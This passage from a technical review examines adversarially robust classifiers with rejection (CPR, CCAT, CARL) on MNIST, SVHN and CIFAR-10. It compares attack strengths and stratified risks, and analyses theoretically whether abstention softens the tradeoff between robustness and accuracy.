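CPR loses to simpler methods on MNIST at the training budget when the rejection loss gives enough weight to large perturbations.

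| Ramp | TRADES, confidence rejection | TRADES, CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ($t=1$) | 0.095 | 0.292 |
| Squared ($t=2$) | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| $t=3$ | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| $t=4$ | 0.065 | 0.058 |

CPR does not lead under the squared ramp or under the losses for $t=1$ and $t=3$. Chen and colleagues report the last two results in their appendix, but in the main text they call the squared ramp the only exception. They explain that small perturbations of MNIST digits are easy to classify, whereas CPR tends to reject large ones.

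The robustness of CPR with TRADES falls from 95.8% at $\alpha = 0$, under the strongest outer attack, to 0.4% at $\alpha = 1$, under one of the inner attacks. An attacker with the full budget of 0.3 can therefore make CPR refuse almost any digit. Without rejection, the same TRADES network answered 89.3% of the digits correctly under every attack tried at that budget. For a system that can't tolerate refusals, adding CPR would remove nearly all of that robustness.

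The margin of defeat under the squared ramp is less certain than the table suggests, because the curve between the last two measurements, at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, is a straight-line interpolation. The published losses imply a risk of about 0.07 at the first point and close to 1 at the second, so the line passes through about 0.38 at $\alpha = 2/3$. But up to that point CPR can't do worse than its base classifier, whose measured error was 0.107. The real curve must therefore be lower there, assuming that the attacks on the base classifier found nearly all its errors.

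The squared-ramp loss could be from about 0.05 to 0.16, depending on where the curve rises after 2/3. The 0.075 for confidence rejection falls within that range, so the ranking under this ramp can't be determined without measuring a few more points.

Rejection hurts performance much less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Under the strongest inner attack, CPR with TRADES scores 45.9% at $\alpha = 1$, compared with 48.7% for the network without rejection. The consistency radius is a smaller share of the budget on CIFAR-10, and the network's robustness doesn't collapse just beyond the training budget as it does on MNIST.

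### How much the choice of attack matters

Chen and colleagues also ran their attacks on CPR one at a time. The table shows CPR's remaining robustness at $\alpha = 0$ after each outer attack and after all of them combined. The "confident error" attack raises the probability of a wrong class without accounting for CPR's search. The "consistent error" attack is also designed to keep the wrong answer in place after the search.

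| CPR classifier | AutoAttack | Confident error | Consistent error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |

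AutoAttack alone would have overstated CPR's performance by 4 points on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and by 9 points on SVHN with TRADES. AutoAttack is not designed to push an image beyond the point where its label changes, and CPR rejects images left at that point.

On the photographs, almost all of the improvement over AutoAttack comes from aiming for a confident wrong answer. Taking CPR's search into account adds only 0.1 to 0.8 points. The search may have few weaknesses to exploit, or the approximated gradient may be too crude to find them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

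The inner attacks give less consistent results. On MNIST with adversarial training, lowering the confidence at the attacked image leaves 50.9% robustness at $\alpha = 1$, and lowering it at both images leaves 12.3%. The attack that makes the two predictions disagree is the weakest of the three, leaving 65.8%, but it is the strongest against the TRADES version, leaving 0.4%. Testing with that attack alone would lead to opposite conclusions about two very similar classifiers. Since individual attacks vary this much, some failures probably escape all of them.

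On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an attacker who could always defeat the search would reduce CPR to its base classifier. With TRADES as the base, the risk would rise from 0.429 to about 0.513, slightly above the 0.500 for a confidence threshold. CPR's whole advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the search withstanding stronger attacks than those tested.

The MNIST result at 0.4 is even more vulnerable, because the base classifiers have no robustness at that budget. With an exact search, the risk of CPR with TRADES could not exceed the base classifier's error at 0.3. Chen and colleagues measured that error as 10.7% but CPR's risk as 13.3%, so either the search misses some nearby changes of class or the base classifier makes more errors at 0.3 than the attacks found.

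CCAT is less robust under a better attack than its published result suggested. Its designers evaluated it with a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. Chen and colleagues ran that attack with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, then compared it with their own confident-error attack, which had 200 steps and five restarts. The percentages below are robust accuracies with detection, which don't penalize CCAT for often rejecting barely altered images.

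| Data and budget | Original attack | Confident-error attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

On SVHN at the larger budget, an attack with fewer steps reduced CCAT from handling most images to handling fewer than one in ten. Nobody outside the original team appears to have tested CPR in the same way.

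### Tests by other researchers

Searches up to October 2026 found no independent replication of CPR, no stronger attack on it, and no test of it on larger images or networks. The most similar method found, from *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023), also rejects inputs near the decision boundary. But it first trains the network on the test inputs, without their labels, so its performance wouldn't show how well CPR works with an ordinary network.

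The only outside test found for rectified rejection is the comparison by Chen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rectified rejection did slightly worse than adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold, by 12 images in 1,000, which is well within the range of chance. Pang and colleagues had reported a small gain, on a larger network and by a different measure. That gain is too small for this comparison to detect, so the result neither confirms nor refutes it, though it does make a large benefit unlikely.

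Other teams have tested some of the older rejectors. Pang and colleagues found that both CARL and ATRO did worse than a plain confidence threshold on attacked CIFAR-10 images. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) compares CCAT with a classifier based on error-correcting codes and also finds that CCAT over-rejects. Under PGD, CCAT gave no wrong answers, but only because it rejected every attacked input, even at small budgets where the other classifiers could still answer correctly. The absence of wrong answers is probably partly due to the choice of attack, since the confident-error attack did get wrong answers past CCAT.

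Addepalli tested feature-level smoothing with both kinds of adaptive attack. The strongest error-seeking attack left 69.71% accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images, and the strongest rejection-seeking attack made the classifier reject 50.8% of images. These two numbers aren't enough to calculate a stratified risk, which also depends on how many images fail under both attacks. The rejection-seeking attack is still needed because accuracy on accepted images doesn't measure how often an attacker can force a rejection.

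The largest recent benchmark of robust selective classifiers leaves out CPR and rectified rejection. Sournac and colleagues compared six existing kinds of adversarial training with their own on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using much larger networks than the ResNet-20, and rejected images whose predicted probabilities were too evenly spread. Their main measure is the share of inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all possible rejection rates. It doesn't penalize rejecting a barely altered image, so it can't replace a robust error curve.

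The benchmark still matters when choosing a base classifier, because higher robust accuracy didn't reliably improve rejection. Compared with standard adversarial training, a recent method called IKL-AT raised accuracy averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images from 68.05% to 69.90%, but its main rejection score got slightly worse, going from 7.85 to 8.00 (lower is better). When Sournac and colleagues fixed the permitted risk at 5%, three of the strongest existing methods could answer only 18% to 26% of the attacked images. Even those figures may be optimistic, because they come from AutoAttack, which isn't designed to get wrong answers past a rejection rule.

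## Does abstention soften the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy?

Abstention softens the tradeoff but doesn't generally remove it. "Abstention helps" can mean that it lowers the robust error reachable at a given clean accuracy, that it removes the tradeoff, or that it turns the losses into rejections of clean inputs. Clean accuracy here means the share of all unaltered inputs that the classifier answers correctly, so rejecting a clean input that it would have got right lowers clean accuracy. Theory and experiments mostly support the view that abstention lowers robust error but also leads the classifier to reject some clean inputs. The tradeoff disappears only under special conditions.

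### Features that an attacker can reverse

Adversarial training makes networks less accurate, which could be a flaw in the training or an unavoidable consequence of robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the loss is unavoidable in one simple setting. They argue that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from ordinary ones.

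The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version of this setting with concrete numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature $x_0$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.9 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.1\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\frac{10y}{\sqrt d},\,1\Big)$$

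When $d = 10{,}000$, each weak feature is shifted towards the label by 0.1 and has noise of standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has noise of standard deviation only 0.01, so its sign is almost never wrong. The strong feature alone is right 90% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can move the mean of each weak feature to 0.1 on the wrong side of zero, and averaging them then gives the wrong label almost every time. The strong feature would have to move by more than 1 to change sign, so it is still right 90% of the time.

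No classifier can combine the accuracy of the weak features with the robustness of the strong one. After the attack, the weak features of a $+1$ input look like those of a clean $-1$ input. If its strong feature is right, the whole input looks like a clean $-1$ input whose strong feature is wrong. Clean inputs with a wrong strong feature make up a tenth of the clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must label at least 90% of them correctly. It therefore mislabels at least 90% of the attacked inputs that resemble them. These proportions limit its robust accuracy to at most 9%.

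Rejection can help a great deal here. Suppose the budget is 0.16 and rejecting altered inputs carries no penalty ($\alpha = 0$). An ordinary classifier can't exceed 90% robust accuracy, because the attacker can remove all information about the label from each weak feature by shifting it by 0.1. A selective classifier can average the weak features and reject whenever the average is within 0.08 of zero. It answers 97.7% of clean inputs correctly, and its robust error with detection is 2.3%.

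Rejection lets the classifier use the weak features against larger attacks, but not against arbitrarily large ones. Robustness with rejection at a budget of $\epsilon$ is equivalent to standard robustness at $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$, and the weak features become useless when this equivalent budget reaches 0.1. No selective classifier can then get its risk below 10%. This happens at $\epsilon = 0.2$ when $\alpha = 0$, and at about $\epsilon = 0.133$ when $\alpha = 1/2$.

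### Do real images force a tradeoff?

In that example, some inputs from different classes lie very close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that in common image datasets, by contrast, images from different classes lie farther apart than robustness at the usual perturbation budgets requires.

The paper proves that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius $r$. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it nearer to its own class, so the answer doesn't change. The classifier's underlying score also changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance near the data.

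This is a strong reply to the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy on photographs, but it has two limits. The gap between classes in a finite dataset is always at least as large as the true gap, because adding images can reveal closer pairs but can't remove those already found. The theorem also assumes that we know where every possible image of each class lies. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and it emphasizes the amount of training data.

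If the classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the best possible classifier without rejection has zero robust error, so rejection can't improve on it. Any benefit of rejection on photographs would then come from the shortcomings of trained networks. Those shortcomings are large, so rejection could still be useful, but better training could reduce its benefit.

### A one-dimensional example

All three claims are easy to check when each input is a single number. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred at $+2$ for one class and $-2$ for the other. The classes are equally common, and the attacker can move an input by $\epsilon = 1$. The base classifier predicts the class from the input's sign, and the selective versions reject every input within $\delta$ of zero.

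| $\delta$ | Clean, right | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Risk at $\alpha=0$ | Risk at $\alpha=1/2$ | Risk at $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never rejects) | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1/4 | 96.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| 1/2 | 93.3% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% |

For example, when $\delta = 1/2$ and $\alpha = 0$, the classifier fails on the 6.7% of inputs that start on the wrong side of zero or less than 0.5 from zero on the correct side.

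No selective classifier can do better than 6.7% at $\alpha = 0$ or 10.6% at $\alpha = 1/2$. To see this, let an attacker against an ordinary classifier shift every input by $r$ towards the other class. The bell curves are then centred at $\pm(2-r)$, and no ordinary classifier does better on them than answering by sign. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, the equivalence gives a lowest stratified risk of

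$$\Phi\big(-(2-r)\big), \qquad r = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$ this is 14.7%, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is 15.9%, the same as without rejection. The advantage of rejection therefore shrinks to zero as the inner radius approaches the full budget.

At most levels of clean accuracy, abstention lowers the robust error that a classifier can reach. An ordinary classifier with 93.3% clean accuracy has a robust error of at least 15.9%, while a selective one can reach 6.7% at $\alpha = 0$. Abstention does not help at the maximum clean accuracy of 97.7%, because a classifier can reach it only by answering every clean input.

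In this example, abstention creates a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. Without rejection, answering by sign gives both the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust error. A developer who allows rejection has to decide how many clean answers to give up for robustness.

Abstention does replace lost accuracy with rejected clean inputs, though some of those rejections prevent errors. At $\delta = 1/2$, the classifier rejects 6.1% of clean inputs, made up of 4.4% it would have classified correctly and 1.7% it would have misclassified.

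Abstention helps most when the rejection zone is small. At $\alpha = 0$, widening the zone slightly from zero lowers the risk by about 4.5 percentage points for each point of clean accuracy lost. This rate falls to about 2.1 at $\delta = 1/4$ and 1 at $\delta = 1/2$. Beyond that, a wider zone raises the risk, because rejections of clean inputs count as failures and become the main problem.

### A larger rejection region costs clean answers

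Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove a general tradeoff of this kind for two classes. They use two error rates:

- The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier misclassifies or rejects.
- The adversarial error is the share of perturbed inputs that it accepts and misclassifies.

The theorem covers the case where the rejection region grows while the decision boundary stays fixed. All clean inputs in the added region now count as errors, including those the classifier used to label correctly, so the nominal error rises. Perturbed inputs there that it used to mislabel become harmless rejections, so the adversarial error falls. This holds however the developer chose the region, so in this sense the tradeoff persists for every method of abstaining.

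The theorem models the attacker only as a change in each class's probability distribution. This attacker doesn't respond when the rejection region grows, whereas a real one would. The adversarial error can't rise even if the attacker responds, because a larger region leaves fewer inputs that the classifier accepts and mislabels.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that some clean inputs of the relevant class fall in the added region. Otherwise the nominal error doesn't change, and the theorem's strict tradeoff disappears. Suppose all clean inputs of one class lie between 0.7 and 0.9, all clean inputs of the other lie between $-0.9$ and $-0.7$, and the attack budget is $\epsilon = 1$. No ordinary classifier can be robust on more than half of the inputs, because an attacker can move any two inputs of different classes to the same point. But a classifier that answers by sign and rejects everything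 within 0.5 of zero answers every clean input correctly, and no attack within the budget can make it give a wrong answer.

By the separation condition, abstention can remove the tradeoff at $\alpha = 0$ when the gap between the classes is more than $\epsilon$ but less than $2\epsilon$.

The theorem doesn't extend to stratified risk because the adversarial error never penalizes rejecting a perturbed input. In the bell-curve example at $\alpha = 1/2$, widening the zone from $\delta = 1/4$ to $\delta = 1/2$ lowers clean accuracy and raises the stratified risk from 10.6% to 15.9%.

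Even with a fixed boundary, the choice of abstention region affects the tradeoff. Al Makdah and colleagues derive a condition for the best region on a line: a small extension at any edge must lower the adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. Otherwise, the developer could extend the region at the edge with the better rate, shrink it at another, and get a lower adversarial error for the same nominal error. In their test on two exponential distributions, the nominal error without abstention is 0.31. At every nominal error between 0.31 and 1, the region that satisfies the condition has a lower adversarial error than one with arbitrarily chosen edges.

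They also trained four MNIST classifiers with different limits on how fast the output could change, and attacked them with perturbations of up to 0.3. Without rejection, the classifiers showed the ordinary tradeoff, with the strictest limit giving the lowest adversarial error and the highest nominal error, and the loosest limit giving the reverse. Within each classifier, raising the confidence threshold for accepting an answer traded one error for the other. The reported adversarial errors may be too low, since the attacks were designed to cause misclassification and not to get past the threshold.

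### Training the classifier and the rejection region together

*Playing it Safe* seems to contradict this theorem. Laidlaw and Feizi claim that CARL, which trains the classifier and the rejection region together, produces a more accurate and robust classifier than an adversarially trained network that rejects inputs near its decision boundary. Their natural and adversarial errors are nearly the same as Al Makdah and colleagues' two error rates, except that the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input.

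The table shows the settings that best support the claim. The CARL versions differ in surrogate loss and in the weight $\lambda$ on adversarial error.

| Data and classifier | Clean, right | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base network without rejection | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| MNIST, CARL with $\ell^{(1)}$, $\lambda=8$ | 98.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
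| MNIST, CARL with $\ell^{(2)}$, $\lambda=1$ | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, base network without rejection | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10, CARL with $\ell^{(2)}$, $\lambda=1/4$ | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, rejection within 4/255 of the boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CARL with $\ell^{(2)}$, $\lambda=1/2$ | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |

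On MNIST, CARL halves the adversarial error at the same clean accuracy, and another setting improves both. On CIFAR-10 the advantage is much smaller. With $\lambda = 1/2$, CARL correctly classifies 1.5 percentage points more of the clean images than the boundary rule, and its adversarial error is 1 point lower. The comparison somewhat favors the boundary rule, because CARL was tested against six attacks and the boundary rule against only one.

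Not every setting does this well. CARL with $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\lambda = 1$ answers 68.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, 5.2 points more than the boundary rule at 4/255, but its adversarial error is 6.6 points higher. CARL also may not outperform other baselines, since it did worse than a plain confidence threshold in Pang and colleagues' tests.

These results are consistent with the theorem. Al Makdah and colleagues hold the boundary fixed and vary only the rejection region, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi compare networks that differ in both. A network with a better boundary can beat another on both errors, even though enlarging the rejection region of either would still make it reject more clean inputs. Al Makdah and colleagues leave open whether tuning the boundary and the rejection region together improves the tradeoff, and CARL's results are modest evidence that it does.

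Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that joint training might help because a classifier that may reject inputs between the neighbourhoods of the two classes can use a simpler boundary, which takes less capacity. Without rejection, a robust classifier needs a complicated boundary that weaves between those neighbourhoods. A classifier that may reject can also make its rejection zone wider in some places than in others.

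CARL still trades clean accuracy for robustness. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell^{(1)}$, raising $\lambda$ from 1/2 to 4 cut the adversarial error from 55.2% to 13.9%, but also cut clean accuracy from 82.1% to 54.3%. These figures don't penalize rejections of barely altered images, so the stratified risk for any $\alpha$ above zero could be considerably worse.

Better ordinary training has since improved both clean accuracy and robust error far more than joint training did. The current leader on RobustBench never rejects and has 93.68% clean accuracy and a robust error of about 26%. The CARL setting with the most similar adversarial error, 28.2%, answered only 64.4% of clean images correctly. This comparison shows that a gap between two 2019 networks is weak evidence about the most abstention can achieve. It doesn't show that rejection is useless, because the leader is a far larger network trained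 on far more data.

### A tradeoff that abstention does remove

*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies a detector that sees many samples and must decide which of two known distributions produced them. An attacker may replace some of the samples. The detector may abstain without penalty if the attacker is present, but abstaining on untouched samples counts as an error.

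They measure success by error exponents. If the probability of an error shrinks roughly like $2^{-\lambda n}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows, its exponent is $\lambda$, and a larger exponent is better. There are four exponents, because each of the two distributions has one for clean samples and one for attacked samples.

Coin flips show how the exponents interact. Suppose a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and the attacker may change any tenth of the flips after seeing them all. If a detector answers "90%" only when the share of heads is high enough, the attacker can get that answer for the 10% coin only when the flips already contain an unusual number of heads before any are changed. The table follows from the theorem for this attacker, with the same clean exponent required for both coins.

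| Exponent for errors on clean flips | Lowest share of heads for the answer "90%" | Exponent for wrong answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (no abstention) | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 77% | 1.37 |

In the middle row, a coin with a 10% chance of heads must produce about 56% heads by chance before the attacker can raise the share to 66%, which happens with probability about $2^{-0.95n}$. The detector is harder to fool than one that never abstains, but it fails more often on clean flips. The tradeoff between clean and adversarial performance remains, but it is now in how quickly errors vanish with more data.

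Abstention does remove a tradeoff between the two kinds of wrong answer under attack. A detector that must always answer can also require 66% heads before it outputs "90%", but it must then output "10%" for anything lower. An attacker can easily push a 90% coin below the threshold, and the exponent for that error is only about 0.11. With abstention, both adversarial exponents can be 0.95 at once. Managoli and colleagues prove that once the clean exponents are fixed, there is no further tradeoff between the adversarial ones. This holds for all three kinds of attacker they consider, including two who can't choose which samples to replace.

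They mention, but don't study, a detector that must answer correctly up to some level of corruption and may abstain only beyond it. This is the same idea as an inner radius. For the coin, suppose the exponent of 0.30 must hold even after the attacker changes 5% of the flips. The detector then has to answer "90%" whenever at least 61% of the flips are heads, and the exponent for wrong answers under the full attack falls from 0.95 to about 0.78. As with images, having to answer after small changes reduces the benefit of abstaining.

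### The exchange rate on photographs

The practical question is how many answers on clean inputs a trained network must give up for each attack it withstands. Sournac and colleagues have the most suitable recent design for measuring this, because each comparison varies only the training objective and its settings. But their main score averages over rejection rates, so it doesn't give the robust error at one chosen rejection rate for clean inputs.

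Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results allow a rough calculation. The robust errors below are for a perturbation budget of 8/255, and those for the selective classifiers are stratified risks at $\alpha = 0.05$.

| ResNet-20 classifier | Clean, right | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 84.8% | 52.4% |
| TRADES, no rejection | 82.1% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial training, confidence rejection | about 81% | 50.1% |
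| Adversarial training, CPR | about 80.5% | 43.3% |

CPR lowers clean accuracy by about 4.3 points and robust error by 9.1 points, a little over two points of robust error for each point of clean accuracy. Replacing standard adversarial training with TRADES instead lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points and robust error by only 1.1, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. On these small networks, rejection therefore reduced robust error more per point of clean accuracy lost than changing the training method did.

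The two selective classifiers lose about the same number of correct clean answers, but confidence rejection lowers the robust error by only 2.3 points. How much abstention softens the tradeoff therefore depends heavily on which inputs the classifier rejects. Abstention would also reduce robust error less for each correct clean answer lost if an application needed answers after larger perturbations.
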